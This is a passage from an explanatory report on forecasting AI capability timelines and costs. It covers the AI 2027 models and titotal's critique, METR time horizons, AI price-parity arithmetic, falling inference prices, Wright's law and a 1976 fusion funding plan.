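| Input | Median and 80% interval |
|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes, treated as exact |
| Horizon needed, Lifland | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) |
| Horizon needed, Jurkovic | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
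| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, measured against the best engineers. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks are cleaner than real work and its contractors are slower than the best engineers. His interval for the required horizon covers nearly 14 doublings. If each doubling takes a steady 4.5 months, AI would reach the top of the interval more than five years after the bottom.

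The model also allows for three kinds of growth. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to slower growth, in which each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the model, AI also increasingly speeds up AI research, whichever kind of growth applies. Lifland's median date was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027, despite a threshold 80 times lower.

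A second model, which Lifland trusts more, splits the threshold into steps. It starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time to reach a horizon of roughly a month. It then adds time for each remaining difference from real work, including 3 months for large codebases and 6 months for working without automatic feedback. Readers can see why the threshold is high and change any single step they disagree with. But most of the steps are guesses about systems that do not exist yet. The simulation draws the step lengths with a positive correlation, so when one step is long, the others tend to be long too. If the draws were independent, long and short steps would partly cancel, and the total would look too certain.

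### Titotal's critique and the authors' reply

The faster curve drew the strongest criticism. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out its equation, which Lifland and Jurkovic had described only in words. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α months.

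The total never exceeds T/α, however large n becomes. If T is 4.5 months and α is 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table shows how this affects the threshold, before accounting for cost or any speed-up in research.

| Threshold | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
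| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
| Any length | no limit | no limit | 45 months |

Lifland's median threshold comes 28 months after Jurkovic's on the steady curve, but only 8 months after it on the faster curve. Multiplying the threshold by a further 120 adds only 4 months on the faster curve, so most of Lifland's uncertainty about the threshold barely affects the date. As a test, a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

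Titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. The curves were nearly identical over the measured period, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The rest of the model drew further objections. The "exponential" option was not exponential once the research speed-up was included. When run backwards, the speed-up implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect of AI tools was 3 to 30%. The write-up included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used a date the forecasters had set by judgement.

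Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied beneath the critique. They accepted several of the errors, including a graph they had circulated that did not represent a typical run of the model, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They disagreed that a forecast should leave out a factor for lack of data, and called their model the "least bad" one available. They kept the faster curve, arguing that going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, because someone who can run a very long project already has most of the skills for a longer one.

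Titotal doubts that this holds for AI, because long projects offer far fewer worked examples than short ones. On the model's median figures, the horizon would go from 1,000 to 10,000 years in about five weeks, too little time for a company to add much computing power or data. Measurement can't settle the question, because no test includes tasks anywhere near that long. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a third-party review, finds titotal's demand for agreement with past data too strict in places. That is fair for thresholds far beyond the data, where a good fit to the past proves little, but the same reasoning leaves no basis for choosing 10% over 5% or 20%.

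Lifland's revised model of May 2025 suggests that the forecast depended more on assumptions about software research than on the shape of the curve. Making α uncertain moved the median by only a month, and letting the acceleration start later in some runs moved it by five months. A better treatment of diminishing returns in software research moved it by 13. The new median was February 2029, with an 80% interval from April 2026 to 2052. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added that a programming error had exaggerated the research speed-up and changed the median by about nine months.

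### A threshold that moved

The group later replaced both models with a single one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old models had, largely because it assumed smaller research speed-ups along the way. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone was by then an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

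Part of that change came from the threshold. Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder needed an 80% horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The update does not report how much the lower threshold alone moved his median, but a factor of three is 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time of four months. His median moved by about a year and a half, so the lower threshold would explain roughly a third of the change if the doubling time stayed constant, and less if it shortened. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the update lists no change to his threshold.

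Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's forecast through both its measured horizon and his impression of it. That isn't necessarily double counting, because if a model with an 80% horizon of about an hour is already very useful to programmers, full automation may require a horizon of less than three years. But the two dates reflect a change in the question as well as in the data. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began to use two other measures to estimate how much progress remained, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their work. In November, it published another update (AI Futures Project, 2026), with a title that puts the expected "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027 after all.

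### Forecasting with both uncertainties

Forecasters usually combine these uncertainties by simulating many whole paths of performance over time. Each run draws a starting level, a slope, a threshold and a type of curve, adds a random shock for every period, and records the date when the path first crosses the threshold. Taking the worst case of each input instead would overstate the total uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction at once. Inputs that depend on one another have to be drawn together. If the latest model's horizon is too high because of a few lucky tasks, for example, the fitted slope is probably too steep as well.

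A simplified version of the AI example shows how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the date. It uses METR's 16-hour starting value and interval, an 80% range of 89 to 193 days for the doubling time, and an 80% range of one month to ten years for the threshold. It treats all three as lognormal and independent, and leaves out shocks and plateaus. The median wait to reach the threshold is about 2.4 years, with an 80% range of 1.1 to 4.3 years. Fixing the threshold at its median of 11 months narrows that range to between 1.6 and 3.7 years, and fixing the doubling time narrows it to between 1.2 and 3.7 years. Fixing the starting value would barely change it.

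Simulation can make guesses look more precise than they are. In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight argues that simulation is worthwhile when a system follows well-understood rules with complicated results, as the climate does. The AI 2027 model mostly extends a single number, so dynomight instead drew 50 plausible continuations of METR's 80% horizons by hand and counted how many had reached each threshold by each year.

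| | 1 month | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of curves that get there by 2050 | 94% | 88% | 54% |
| 10th percentile of the dates | 2028.7 | 2029.5 | 2029.2 |
| Median date | 2032.3 | 2034.8 | 2037.7 |
| 90th percentile of the dates | 2039.3 | 2041.4 | 2045.0 |

Anyone can see what the forecast assumes by looking at the curves, and a reader who disagrees can draw others with the same tool. However, only the forecaster's judgement keeps the curves realistic.

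In one row of the table, the 10th percentile date for the ten-year threshold is earlier than the one for the one-year threshold. This looks impossible, because a rising curve must reach one year first. The percentiles probably include only the curves that reach the threshold by 2050. If so, the ten-year median of 2037.7 is the median of only 54% of the curves. The median for all 50 curves falls between 2045 and 2050, and there is no 90th percentile before 2050. A table of dates should therefore include the curves that do not reach the threshold in its percentiles, and list their share separately, for example as "not by 2050".

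The same applies when a forecaster mixes several types of curve. Titotal drew six curves that were defensible given the mid-2025 data, but did not endorse any of them.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's faster curve with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
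| Gradual acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

The forecaster can combine the curves by giving each one a weight and adding up the weights of those that reach 1.5 months by a given year. Averaging the dates would not work, because one of them is "never". With equal weights, used here only to illustrate the arithmetic, the chance is 50% by the end of 2027 and 83% by the end of 2031, with the remaining 17% on "never". The weights should change as evidence arrives. Even Naam's conversion from the Epoch index, which gives far longer horizons than companies' own records, put the best 80% horizon at only about nine hours in October 2026. That rules out the two fastest curves, and with equal weights on the other four, the chance for the end of 2027 falls to 25%.

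If a forecast gives both the level expected by each date and the date expected for each level, readers can check one against the other. For a record that can't fall, the chance that the horizon is at least a month by the end of 2027 must equal the chance that it first reaches a month by then. Level forecasts can also be tested sooner, because a forecast of next year's level can be proved wrong next year, while a forecast that a level will be reached in 2031 may go untested for years. The table gives both kinds of forecast for the three METR trends, starting from 16 hours in March 2026.

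| Doubling time | Horizon in March 2027 | Horizon in March 2028 | One month reached | Ten years reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 275 hours | 4,700 hours | January 2027 | September 2028 |
| 131 days | 110 hours | 765 hours | June 2027 | November 2029 |
| 196.5 days | 58 hours | 210 hours | January 2028 | September 2031 |

An organisation that has to prepare for a threshold can also act when AI reaches a set level of performance, without forecasting the date. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers in advance, such as the first AI system that completes software projects of several weeks on its own. The trigger must come early enough to leave time to prepare. If preparation takes a year and horizons double every 131 days, the trigger must be set at about a seventh of the threshold, which is 24 hours for a threshold of a working month. If horizons double every 89 days, it must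 be set at a seventeenth, or about 10 hours.

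## When AI becomes cheaper than the alternative

Price parity is the point where a new technology costs the same as the existing way of doing a job. Solar power is an easier first example than AI because a watt of capacity means the same thing every year.

### Solar panels against a cheaper rival

Farmer and Lafond used their random-walk method to forecast the price of solar panels. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. At that rate they would cost about $0.15 per watt in 2030. The solar data has 33 yearly changes and a volatility of 0.15, for which the error formula gives a 95% range of $0.02 to $1.13 per watt in 2030. There is about a 5% chance that the price will not have fallen by then.

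They also imagined a rival technology that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and, like coal, had no long-run trend in price. Solar catches up once its price has fallen by a factor of three, which takes ln 3 / 0.10, or 11 years. The table shows the chance, calculated with their formula, that solar is cheaper than the rival in a given year.

| Year | Rival's price never changes | Rival's price is as volatile as solar's |
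|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 50% | 50% |
| 2030 | 72% | 66% |

If the competing technology's price is volatile, solar still has a 50% chance of being cheaper in 2024, but it becomes more likely that solar gets cheaper much earlier or much later than that. Even if the competing price is perfectly steady, there is more than a one in four chance that solar is still more expensive in 2030.

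A forecast of module prices also covers only part of the cost of solar electricity. Buyers must pay for mounting, wiring and installation too, and Farmer and Lafond note that these other costs had fallen more slowly than module prices. Suppose a plant costs $2 per watt, of which $0.82 is for modules. If the modules fall to $0.15, an 82% drop, and nothing else changes, the plant still costs $1.33, only 34% less than before. Coal has a similar limit. Fuel made up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and because its price had no downward trend, better power stations could reduce the total only by a limited amount.

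### When the rival improves too

If the alternative is also getting cheaper, only the difference between the two rates closes the gap:

wait = ln(price ratio) / (new technology's rate of fall − rival's rate of fall).

If solar's rival becomes 5% cheaper each year, the wait doubles from 11 years to 22. If the rival becomes 10% cheaper each year, solar never catches up. Small errors in the rates also change the date much more, because the formula now divides by the small difference between them. If the rival becomes 4% cheaper each year, the wait is 18 years, and at 6% it is 27.

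For AI, the alternative is usually a person's work. Wages rarely fall, but the price of getting a task done can fall because people use AI too. If an AI programming assistant cuts a four-hour task to three hours and the wage stays the same, a fully automatic system has to beat a price that is a quarter lower.

### The cost of a successful task

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is typically a bit shorter than a word. Buyers want finished work, so they also pay for failed attempts and for someone to check the results. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, it takes on average one divided by that chance to get one success. At a success rate of 25%, for example, it takes four attempts. Therefore

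cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate.

The figure to compare it with is the hourly wage times the hours a person would need.

Suppose a task takes a person four hours at $75 an hour, or $300. An AI attempt costs $20, and checking it takes half an hour of the person's time, or $37.50, for a total of $57.50 per attempt. At a 50% success rate, each success costs $57.50 / 0.5, or $115. At 10%, it costs $575. The AI and the person cost the same at a success rate of about 19%.

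In this example, raising the success rate helps more than making the AI cheaper. Even if attempts were free, checking would cost $75 per success at a 50% success rate and $375 at 10%, so at 10% no price cut could make the AI competitive. As with the solar plant, whether the AI is competitive ends up depending mostly on the part of the cost that falls slowly.

The formula assumes that retrying works, but Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs usually give the same result, so a retry will often fail too. A more cautious buyer would let the AI try once and give the task to a person if it fails. The expected cost is then $57.50 plus $300 times the failure rate, or $207.50 at 50% success and $327.50 at 10%. The break-even success rate is still 19%, because with either approach the AI saves money only if an attempt and its check cost less than $300 times the success rate. But the saving at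 50% success halves, from $185 to $92.50.

Checking can also miss failures. If it misses one in ten, and each missed failure causes $2,000 of damage, the cautious buyer's expected cost at 50% success rises to $292.50, which eliminates nearly all of the saving.

Actual attempt costs vary widely between models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that work with data, calculated costs from list prices on 6 October 2026. A run of its basic agent cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM. Adding $37.50 for checking to each reduces the difference from about 150-fold to about 22%. Astra would then be better value if it succeeded on at least 61% of tasks and GLM on 50%.

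The success rate also depends on how the buyer uses the model. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an agent given the original description of one software bug fixed it in 47% of runs at low thinking effort and 99% at high effort. More structured instructions also raised the success rate on that bug to over 99%, so a buyer might get the same improvement without paying for more computing. The study's other four tasks show less about the effect of effort because the agent almost always solved most of them anyway.

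Spending more on an agent does not always make it more successful. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use varied greatly between runs of the same coding task, and that runs with more tokens were not more successful. One likely reason is that agents also use many tokens when they are stuck. A forecaster should therefore take the cost and the success rate from the same runs, rather than combining the price of a cheap setting with the success rate of an expensive one.

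### How fast AI prices are falling

Published estimates of how fast AI prices fall range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year, mainly because they hold different things fixed.

AI prices fall fastest when measured per token, for models that reach a given benchmark score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that in Epoch AI's analysis of April 2023 to March 2025, this price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. But a model with cheaper tokens may need many more of them, so *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. It found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year from April 2024 to November 2025.

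Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, since 2023. The estimate draws on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Zhu instead tracked list prices across the whole market and adjusted them for the capability of the models on sale.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall | Time for a tenfold fall |
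|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier analysis | Benchmark score, price per token | 9- to 900-fold | 4 to 13 months |
| Roodman | Benchmark score, cheapest method | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, cost of the whole test | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| Zhu, per token | Estimated capability, whole market | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years |
| Zhu, per completed task | Estimated capability, whole market | Unclear | Unknown |

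Token prices can mislead in either direction. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell only by a factor of three because each GPT-5.2 token cost more. Someone who looked only at token prices would have concluded that the work had become more expensive.

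The most striking example of falling prices is unrepresentative. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats Epoch's comparison of two models that scored about 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. In January 2025, o3 cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 0.04 cents. The price fell at least 80-fold a year, several times the average that Roodman found.

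The fall has slowed, which the average doesn't show. According to *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, an account of Epoch's report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, the fall was 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years. Those rates are equivalent to 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. If the slower rate continues, a tenfold fall will take a year and a half instead of 11 months.

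Prices for real work may also fall more slowly than prices for benchmark scores. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports Epoch's own warning that developers can tune models to a test without improving them equally on real tasks. The risk is greatest for small, cheap models trained to imitate larger ones, since these tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. These models also set the low prices in such studies.

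### Why Zhu's index falls so slowly

Zhu built a hedonic price index, which uses the prices of many models to estimate how much buyers pay for extra capability, and then how the price of a given level of capability changes over time. From January 2025 to July 2026 that price fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. An index that followed each model's own list price fell only 7% a year. Almost all the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, so a customer who stayed with the same model gained very little.

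The hedonic index describes the whole market, whereas Roodman and Gundlach and colleagues focus on the cheapest ways to reach a given score. This explains only part of the difference, since even the lowest price per token among the more capable models in Zhu's data fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year. The rate of decline also depends on the period. Half of the index's total fall came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not measurably fall from January to July 2026.

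The result also depends on the benchmarks behind the capability scale. Zhu flagged six of them because the results of models from different years suggested that some models had seen the questions in training. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the calculation it cut the yearly fall from 59% to 32%. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which can change even when the ranking doesn't.

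Zhu's data show neither a rise nor a fall in the cost of a completed task. The estimates range from a fall of 38% a year to a rise of 120%, and every interval includes zero. Each model's token count comes from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest prices, so they do not contradict Roodman's result.

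The 5-fold to 13-fold range is the most relevant for predicting when AI will do a particular job more cheaply than a person, if the buyer is willing to switch models. Zhu's index is better suited to measuring inflation or the price of AI services in general. What businesses actually pay differs from both. Fortune (2026) reports that American businesses' average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, according to data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. But the share of their usage going to frontier models also fell, from 53% in early August to 45% in September, so some of the saving came from using less capable models.

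### New capabilities start out expensive

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell, but they also estimate that the cost of running the best models on a benchmark grew 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they held the cost of the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. A chart of the best scores at any price therefore overstates how quickly results improve on a fixed budget.

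In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked whether this was also true of METR's time horizons. He used a METR chart that shows the horizon each model reached at different levels of spending. Dividing the model's cost for a task by the time a person takes to do it gives an hourly cost that can be compared with a wage. The human engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour.

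At their most economical, the models cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for o3. But they became much more expensive near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. These are costs per attempt, and half the attempts fail at a model's 50% horizon. Each success therefore costs about twice as much, or $240 an hour for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks and $700 an hour for o3 at its full horizon, not including the cost of checking the work.

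Ord concluded that AI agents' practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He called his evidence moderate, and it has serious gaps. He had only a handful of models, and he compared their costs with their time horizons instead of their release dates. METR also had to estimate prices for the OpenAI models, and he suspected its estimates were several times too high. If they were three times too high, GPT-5's successes on two-hour tasks cost $80 an hour, less than the engineer.

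Epoch AI replied that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best available when it came out, so his data could not show how quickly the same ability later becomes cheaper. It roughly estimated that the cost falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the 10-fold rate, a large software project that costs $50,000 when an AI first completes it could cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Epoch added that the fall might slow, because models below a certain size may never make capable agents.

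Both arguments can be right, because together they determine a delay:

delay = ln(first cost / human cost) / ln(yearly fall in cost).

If Ord's figures are right, o3 cost 5.8 times as much as a person for each successful hour of work. If prices fall at Epoch's rates, AI would match the human price for the same work after 9 to 13 months. A new ability that first costs 60 times the human price would take 1.8 to 2.5 years to match it.

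The delay grows, as Ord expects, only if each new ability initially costs a larger multiple of the human price than the last. Suppose that multiple doubles every year, while the cost of any given ability falls tenfold a year. Tasks that AI does more cheaply than people would then take 1.3 years to advance as far as the frontier does in one. A task length that doubles every four months on METR's chart would double about every five months among those cheaper tasks.

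### Good enough and cheap enough

AI can take over a task on economic grounds only once it does the work well enough and costs less than the alternative, so the date that matters is the later of the two. If AI first meets the standard in 2028 but costs ten times the human price, and its cost falls tenfold a year, it matches the human price in 2029 and can take over from then. If it already costs a tenth of the human price when it meets the standard, it can take over in 2028, and cheaper models would not have brought that date forward.

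When the dates are uncertain, the median date for AI to be both good enough and cheap enough can be later than either separate median. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will be good enough by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance that it will be cheap enough by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 25%, so the median date for meeting both conditions is later than 2028. But the two are related, since a better success rate also lowers the cost of each success. A simulation can allow for this by drawing both dates from a joint distribution and recording the later one in each run.

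The required success rate also depends on the costs. One example is a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and the gently sloping success curve that roughly fits Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose a person costs $75 an hour and an AI attempt costs $5 for each hour of human work it replaces. If checking takes an eighth as long as doing the work, AI breaks even at a 19% success rate, which the curve falls to for tasks of about 130 hours. If checking takes half as long as the work, AI needs a 57% success rate to break even, which limits it to tasks shorter than about eight hours. METR has no data at 130 hours, so that figure is only an illustration. But the example shows that neither the 50% nor the 80% horizon marks the point where AI becomes worth using for a buyer, because that point depends heavily on how easy the work is to check.

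Some work has to meet a certain standard, however cheap it is. An Epoch AI researcher forecasting when AI could automate parts of their own job counted a task as done only if they would want to use the result in practice. They gave a 10% chance that AI could move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. For those tasks, a forecast based only on falling prices would have put the crossing too early.

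### From parity to adoption

Even after AI becomes good enough and cheaper, buyers take time to switch. The cost per success leaves out one-time spending on connecting the AI to a company's systems, training staff and changing how they work. Suppose this costs $50,000, and the AI then saves $185 per task, as in the earlier example with retries. The company recovers its money after about 270 tasks. A company that does 1,000 tasks a year needs about three months, but one that does 50 needs more than five years. Both face the same prices and wages, so a single parity date cannot describe when they will adopt AI.

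Falling prices can themselves delay adoption. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why a customer would adopt a service now if a better and cheaper one will arrive within months. If the customer pays only running costs, this is a weak reason to wait, because they can start saving now and switch later. Waiting makes more sense when the set-up cost is large and likely to fall. If the $50,000 set-up cost would fall to $25,000 in a year, a company that does fewer than 135 tasks a year would save more by waiting.

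Technologies also reach parity at different times in different places. Farmer and Lafond cite an accepted bid of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for a solar plant in Dubai in 2014, while solar power in Germany cost the equivalent of 9 to 16 cents in 2013. For AI, parity depends similarly on local wages. If a worker earns $25 an hour instead of $75, the four-hour task costs $100 and checking costs $12.50. The AI attempt still costs $20, so the break-even success rate rises from 19% to 33%.

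Adoption is harder to extrapolate than price. Farmer and Lafond extended the past growth of solar power and projected that it would supply 20% of energy consumption by 2027. An International Energy Agency scenario meant to be favourable to renewables had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050, and electricity is only part of energy consumption. Farmer and Lafond gave no error band for the 2027 figure, and they thought production was more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend.

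## What it costs to keep the trend going

The date on a progress chart is a proxy for the money, computing power and research effort behind the trend. Time itself does not make a technology better or cheaper, so the chart does not show what will happen if the growth of those inputs changes.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) extends the past trend in frontier AI capability by three years. Its forecast for October 2028, converted into a time horizon, is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper warns that the forecast ignores what drives the trend. The interval assumes that the past rate continues, so the true value could easily fall outside it if companies ran short of money or chips in 2027.

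### Wright's law and Sahal's argument

The main alternative to a chart against time is a chart against production. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed that the cost of making an aeroplane falls as a power of the number already built:

cost = a × Q^(−w).

Q is cumulative production, the number of units made so far, and w measures how strongly cost responds to it. *From Sputnik to Starship* fits this curve to space launches. Each 1% increase in the total payload capacity launched went with a 0.34% fall in the cost per kilogram, so w is 0.34 and each doubling of the total corresponds to a fall of about 21%.

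Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Wright's law can produce a straight line on a chart against time. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, then Q = Q₀ × e^(gt), and substituting this into Wright's law gives

cost = a × Q₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt).

Cost therefore falls exponentially at the rate wg, as in the generalised Moore's law, but only while production keeps growing at rate g. Suppose w is 0.34 and cumulative production doubles every three years. Halving the cost then requires a 7.7-fold increase in cumulative production, which takes about nine years. If yearly output instead stays at its present level, the same increase takes about 29 years, because each year's output adds a smaller percentage to the total.

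### Why the better fit doesn't reveal the cause

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law and Moore's law on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Wright's law was slightly more accurate in their hindcasts, but accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

The two laws nearly tied because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and by Sahal's argument the laws are equivalent under that condition. When Nagy and colleagues calculated w from each technology's rates of cost decline and production growth, the results closely matched those from fitting Wright's law directly. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' forecasts usually miss in the same direction and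 by similar amounts.

But the laws make different predictions when production growth changes. If a government doubles the growth rate of solar panel production, Wright's law predicts that prices will fall faster, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few technologies with non-exponential production growth to test which law is right. They also tried a formula that combined time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast badly, because they could not tell from the data how much of the decline was due to each.

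Even if Wright's law clearly predicted costs better than the alternatives, that would not prove that production lowers costs. Falling costs also raise production, because lower prices attract more buyers. Costs may also fall for outside reasons, such as advances in another industry.

The Second World War provided a better test, because the US military ordered weapons according to battlefield needs, and production rose steeply and then fell. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) collected 152 monthly records of labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, and cost data for more than 500 military products. Ford's output of one armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. Across their data, experience and the passage of time each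 accounted for about half the decline in costs.

If that split held for another technology, halving the growth of cumulative production would slow the fall in its cost by about a quarter. But Lafond and colleagues found large differences between products, and what they counted as "experience" could include the effects of research that expanded along with production. Wartime manufacturing is also very different from AI development. Their result mainly shows that neither the passage of time nor production is likely to be the only cause of falling costs.

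### A fusion plan with a date for each budget

A forecaster can show how a forecast depends on spending by giving a separate date for each level of it. The US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) did this for nuclear fusion in July 1976. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* set out five funding paths, called Logics, towards a demonstration reactor. The costs below run from 1978 to the reactor's first year of operation, in constant 1978 dollars.

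| Path | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| Logic II | Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic II averages about $580 million a year over 28 years, or about $16 billion in total. Logic V averages about $1.5 billion a year over 13 years, or about $20 billion. Stretching the programme out saves little overall, because laboratories and staff cost money every year. The spending threshold in this plan is therefore a yearly budget that the government has to sustain, not a fixed total that it can spread over more years.

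Funding soon fell below every path that led to a reactor. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, reports that the rapid growth of the 1970s ended in the early 1980s. The administration requested $483 million for 1985 and only $333 million for 1987, and Congress granted less than the request in three of the four years from 1985 to 1988. Prices had risen by at least half since 1978, so in the plan's dollars the two requests were worth no more than about $320 million and $220 million. For the same years, Logic II called for $415 million and $573 million, and Logic III for $686 million and $835 million. In 1995 Congress cut the programme's budget for fiscal year 1996 by about 40% and redirected it towards basic science.

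No one has built a demonstration reactor. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than it directly delivered to start the reaction, but the facility uses a different approach from the reactors in the plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* still lists scientific and technological gaps between current research and a pilot plant.

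The missed dates are weak evidence against the forecasters, because the 1998 date was conditional on the funding in Logic III, and they had said that with too little funding a practical reactor might never come. Still, this history doesn't show that Logic III would have produced a reactor in 1998. ERDA warned that the dates also depended on results in physics and engineering, and that postponing one decision from 1979 to 1983 could move the reactor from 1998 to 2004.

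### When the next step costs too much

For AI, the limit on spending is easiest to picture as a horizontal line on a chart of cost. If the cost of staying on the trend multiplies by a constant factor each year, then

years until the limit = ln(limit / present cost) / ln(yearly growth in cost).

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best models on a benchmark grows 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Someone willing to pay up to 100 times the present cost would reach that limit in 4.2 years at 3-fold growth and in 1.6 years at 18-fold growth. Raising the limit another tenfold adds only 2.1 or 0.8 years, so an error in the growth rate matters more than a fairly large error in the budget.

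Forecasters have long built such limits into their models of AI. An influential early example is the researcher Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates the computing power needed for transformative AI partly from comparisons with the brain. Forecasters who followed Cotra expected spending on training to grow quickly until it approached limits set by the value AI had demonstrated, technology companies' budgets, and the share of national income countries had spent on past megaprojects.

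Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, showed how much a forecast can depend on the assumed growth in spending. In 2022 the institute had asked 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters with strong records, how much the largest AI experiment would cost in future years. Hadshar put their answers into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates when AI could become transformative. Transformative here means that world output grows by more than 15% in a year.

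| Input or result | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
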